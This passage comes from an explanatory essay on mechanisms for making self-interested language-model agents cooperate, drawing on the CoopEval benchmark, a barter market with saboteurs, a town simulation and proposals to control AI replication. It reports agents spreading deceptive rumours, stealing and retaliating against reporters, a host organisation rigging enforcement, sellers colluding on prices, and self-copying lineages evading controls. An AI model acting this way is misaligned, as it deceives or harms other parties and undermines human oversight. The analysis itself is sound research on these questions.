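A developer could try to put the cooperative disposition in a part of the agent that users can't select against. Wang and colleagues did something similar with their shared reward network, the only part of an agent that they selected for the group's success. With a language model, the developer could train the weights on group outcomes and let users choose only the prompts. This would fail if a prompt could override the training, or if users could switch to a rival's model that served them better at others' expense.

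Changing the payoffs that users respond to is safer. If the booking service allows each owner only one open request, flooding it with requests no longer gets anyone an appointment sooner. Owners who care only about their own appointments then have no reason to copy the aggressive setup, and the service doesn't need to know how anyone trained or instructed an assistant.

### Keeping the same partner

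*CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, compares several ways of changing payoffs or encounters so that self-interested agents cooperate. The researchers told six models to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played each other in every combination, in four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing.
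- In the public goods game, three players share a pool with a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If both choose $5, they earn 5 each, but a seller who undercuts to $4 earns 6 and leaves the other with 2.

Without any added mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates:

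| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| New partners each round, with their records | 32% | Not tested |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Changing partners every round roughly halved the benefit of repeated play, even though the models could see what their new partners had done in the last three rounds. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In theory, information about a partner's past partners helps agents distinguish a justified refusal to cooperate from exploitation, but here it reduced cooperation. Making conduct visible is therefore not enough if agents don't reward good conduct.

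Agents may do better if they can leave partners who have a bad record. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when language-model agents had reputations and could cut their links to defectors.

### Mediators and contracts

The mediator in *CoopEval* is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all the agents can see. The agents propose plans and vote on them. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Two delegators then earn 2 each, while a delegator and a defector earn 1 each.

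This plan also helps cooperators spread when they are rare, which is usually difficult. If a share x of the population delegates and the rest defect, delegators earn 1 + x on average and defectors earn 1. Delegators can therefore spread from any starting share, whereas tit-for-tat spreads only if enough of the population already plays it. The mediator in these experiments charged nothing. If it charged 0.05 per use, delegators would need to start at more than 5% of the population.

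Contracts change the payoffs by having players pay each other. Suppose each player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma collects 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and they earn 2 each. A player who defects against a cooperator now keeps 1 of the 3 it earns, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The agents again proposed the terms and voted, and the winning contract took effect only if all the players accepted it.

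### What selection did to the models

The researchers simulated users switching to more successful models by running replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of the six models. They couldn't do this for the two reputation systems because partners keep changing and a match between two models has no fixed payoff.

None of the mechanisms tested under selection became weaker. Repetition improved the most, especially in the public goods game, where payoffs rose from about 33% to 99% of the possible gain. Without a mechanism, selection made outcomes worse. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, would have earned far less in the final population than in one where everyone defected.

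Some models that did well at first lost their advantage. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial mix and the second-lowest at the end. Across all four games with contracts, the two versions of Gemini initially averaged 106% and 114%, while Claude averaged 56%, on a scale where 100% is the payoff from mutual cooperation. A player can exceed 100% only through a side payment or by exploiting a cooperative partner. After selection, no model averaged more than 100%. A high score against a varied group of partners is therefore a poor predictor of which model will spread.

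These results are encouraging, but selection acted on only six existing models, and every run began with equal shares of each. The researchers did not introduce a model or prompt built to exploit the mechanisms. They prove that each main mechanism can support full cooperation among rational players, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. A population that began with mostly unreliable partners might therefore end up defecting under repetition.

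### A market with saboteurs

Ng and Shen tested similar mechanisms in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered for 200 rounds, and an agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers added 4 saboteurs that always defected after round 50, 4 more after round 100, and 8 more after round 150.

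Honest agents earned the most, a total of 1,556, when a free mediator could guarantee both deliveries. They earned 1,352 when agents could change trading partners and 1,209 when agents could only talk. With contracts they earned 1,130, less than with talk alone. Agents needed a new contract for each trade, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without contracts. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, players agreed on one contract for a simple game.

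The researchers then wrote six sets of instructions for smarter saboteurs and tested them against the mediator. The most damaging version spread rumours that honest agents couldn't check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%, but the crudest version increased earnings by 14%. Each version ran only once, so both changes could be due to chance. The ranking of the mechanisms is also based on one run of each.

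Ng and Shen also cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can completely close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and the best collective outcome. Agents that care about the group's welfare can close this gap, but if caring about the group reduces an agent's own payoff, users who choose by private benefit will tend to drop it.

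### Who pays for enforcement?

The worst result in the market, 685, came from letting agents punish one another by spending 1 unit to take 3 from another agent. In the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, earnings were already 41% lower than in the market with talk alone. The honest agents may have been punishing each other. Ng and Shen blame the familiar problem that agents leave punishment to others, but this can't fully explain the result, because if nobody had punished, earnings should have stayed near those of the market with talk alone.

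More capable agents won't necessarily do more of the enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games in which agents could pay to sanction others. According to Ng and Shen, conventional language models contributed at rates of 69% to 94%, compared with 27% to 63% for reasoning models.

If a group charges every member the same compulsory fee to fund the fines, contributors can't gain an advantage over the enforcers by leaving enforcement to them. Mediators and enforceable contracts also avoid this problem, because the system does the enforcing. The researchers ran that system for free in these experiments, but in a real market someone has to pay for it, and whoever runs it has to be trustworthy.

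It may be better to block harmful actions than to punish them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of agents running on Grok models that could steal, attack one another and set fire to buildings. A strict rule that checked each action before it took effect blocked 341 crimes in 18 runs and let none through. Sanctions didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

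Nobody in the town copied agents according to their success, so these sanctions could work only by changing what individual agents chose to do. Under selection, a fine can reduce exploitation even if no agent learns from it, because users have less reason to copy a setup that keeps getting fined.

### Who may copy an agent?

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating modified versions of models as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures on them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers consider centralised, "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction most important.

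Müller and colleagues want these controls in place before AI systems start evolving on their own. They compare the situation to the years before COVID-19, when researchers already knew the routes by which new animal viruses could reach people, and stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry is less worried about the timing, but one of his examples supports acting early. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he points out that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

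Incomplete controls can stop a lineage of AI agents that isn't changing, but they can fail if a variant appears that evades them more often. Suppose each escaped copy would make three more if nobody intervened. Controls that block 80% of these leave 0.6 new copies for each existing one, so the lineage dies out after 2.5 copies on average, including the first. If the controls block only 40% of a variant's copies, each copy leaves 1.8 new ones and the lineage grows.

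Rana and Singh would decide which systems need such controls by checking whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes, produce variants and face selection, and whether it has access to things like browsers or cloud computing. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of where each version's prompts, memories, tools and model changes came from. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and every variant would carry a signature that lets someone revoke it.

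These rules seem feasible for a company that runs its own agents. They would be much harder to enforce on people who have downloaded a model's weights, since they can copy the files privately and remove the checks. A signature helps only if computers refuse to run unsigned agents.

Central control over self-copying also wouldn't stop the aggressive booking assistant, because people made every copy. A regulator would have to control which instructions people share and paste. That would be far more intrusive than stopping software from copying itself. Limiting requests at the booking service would be simpler.

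A central authority over replication could also abuse its power by approving its allies' agents and blocking their rivals' agents. The town simulation offers some evidence of this danger, though only by analogy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the system that checked everyone's actions. With an honest host, there were no crimes. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The rules allowed agents to propose removing the cheating organisation's agents, but none did.

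When every organisation could check a shared record for itself, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers helped to design the record system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published the data. The agents also couldn't attack the system. A shared register of approved agent versions might limit a regulator's power in the same way, but it wouldn't settle who decides which versions to approve.

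### Rivalry between groups

Rewarding groups can shift conflict from within groups to between them. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that cooperation was highest when agents met repeatedly within their groups and the groups also competed with each other. A company might welcome such cooperation within its teams, but it gives the teams no reason to avoid harming outsiders. The foraging groups that Schossau and colleagues scored did not share their rooms with other groups, so no group could gain by taking food from another.

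In the public goods game, rewarding agents for their team's average payoff favours contributing only if the team includes more than 1/k of the agents that share the pool. Suppose 64 agents share a pool with k = 2, and each belongs to a team of four. When one member contributes a unit, the team gets back only 4 × 2/64 = 0.125 units, so it does best if none of its members contribute, even though their interests are fully aligned. A team would need more than 32 members to benefit from contributing. Rewarding a company's agents for the company's results would therefore do little to protect a service that a hundred companies share.

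### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Even a mechanism that produces full cooperation can be harmful. In the traveller's dilemma, the sellers cooperate by both charging $5 instead of undercutting each other to $2. Repetition, mediators and contracts all brought the sellers' average payoff to that level after selection, but the game doesn't count what the customers pay. In a real market this would be price-fixing. *CoopEval*'s impact statement warns about collusion for this reason.

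Agents might also favour each other without an agreement. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether dividing language-model agents into groups is enough to make them favour their own group, and whether this changes when they believe the others are human.

One remedy is to make exploiting outsiders unprofitable. In the earlier example of the two purchasing agents, the scheme gained them 2 overall and cost the customer 5. If the agents' owner had to repay the customer whenever someone discovered the scheme, the scheme's expected profit would be 2 minus 5 times the chance of discovery, so it would lose money if that chance were above 40%. A designer who counted the customer's loss in the agents' score would select against the scheme without relying on the customer to discover it, but only while the designer chose which agents to copy.
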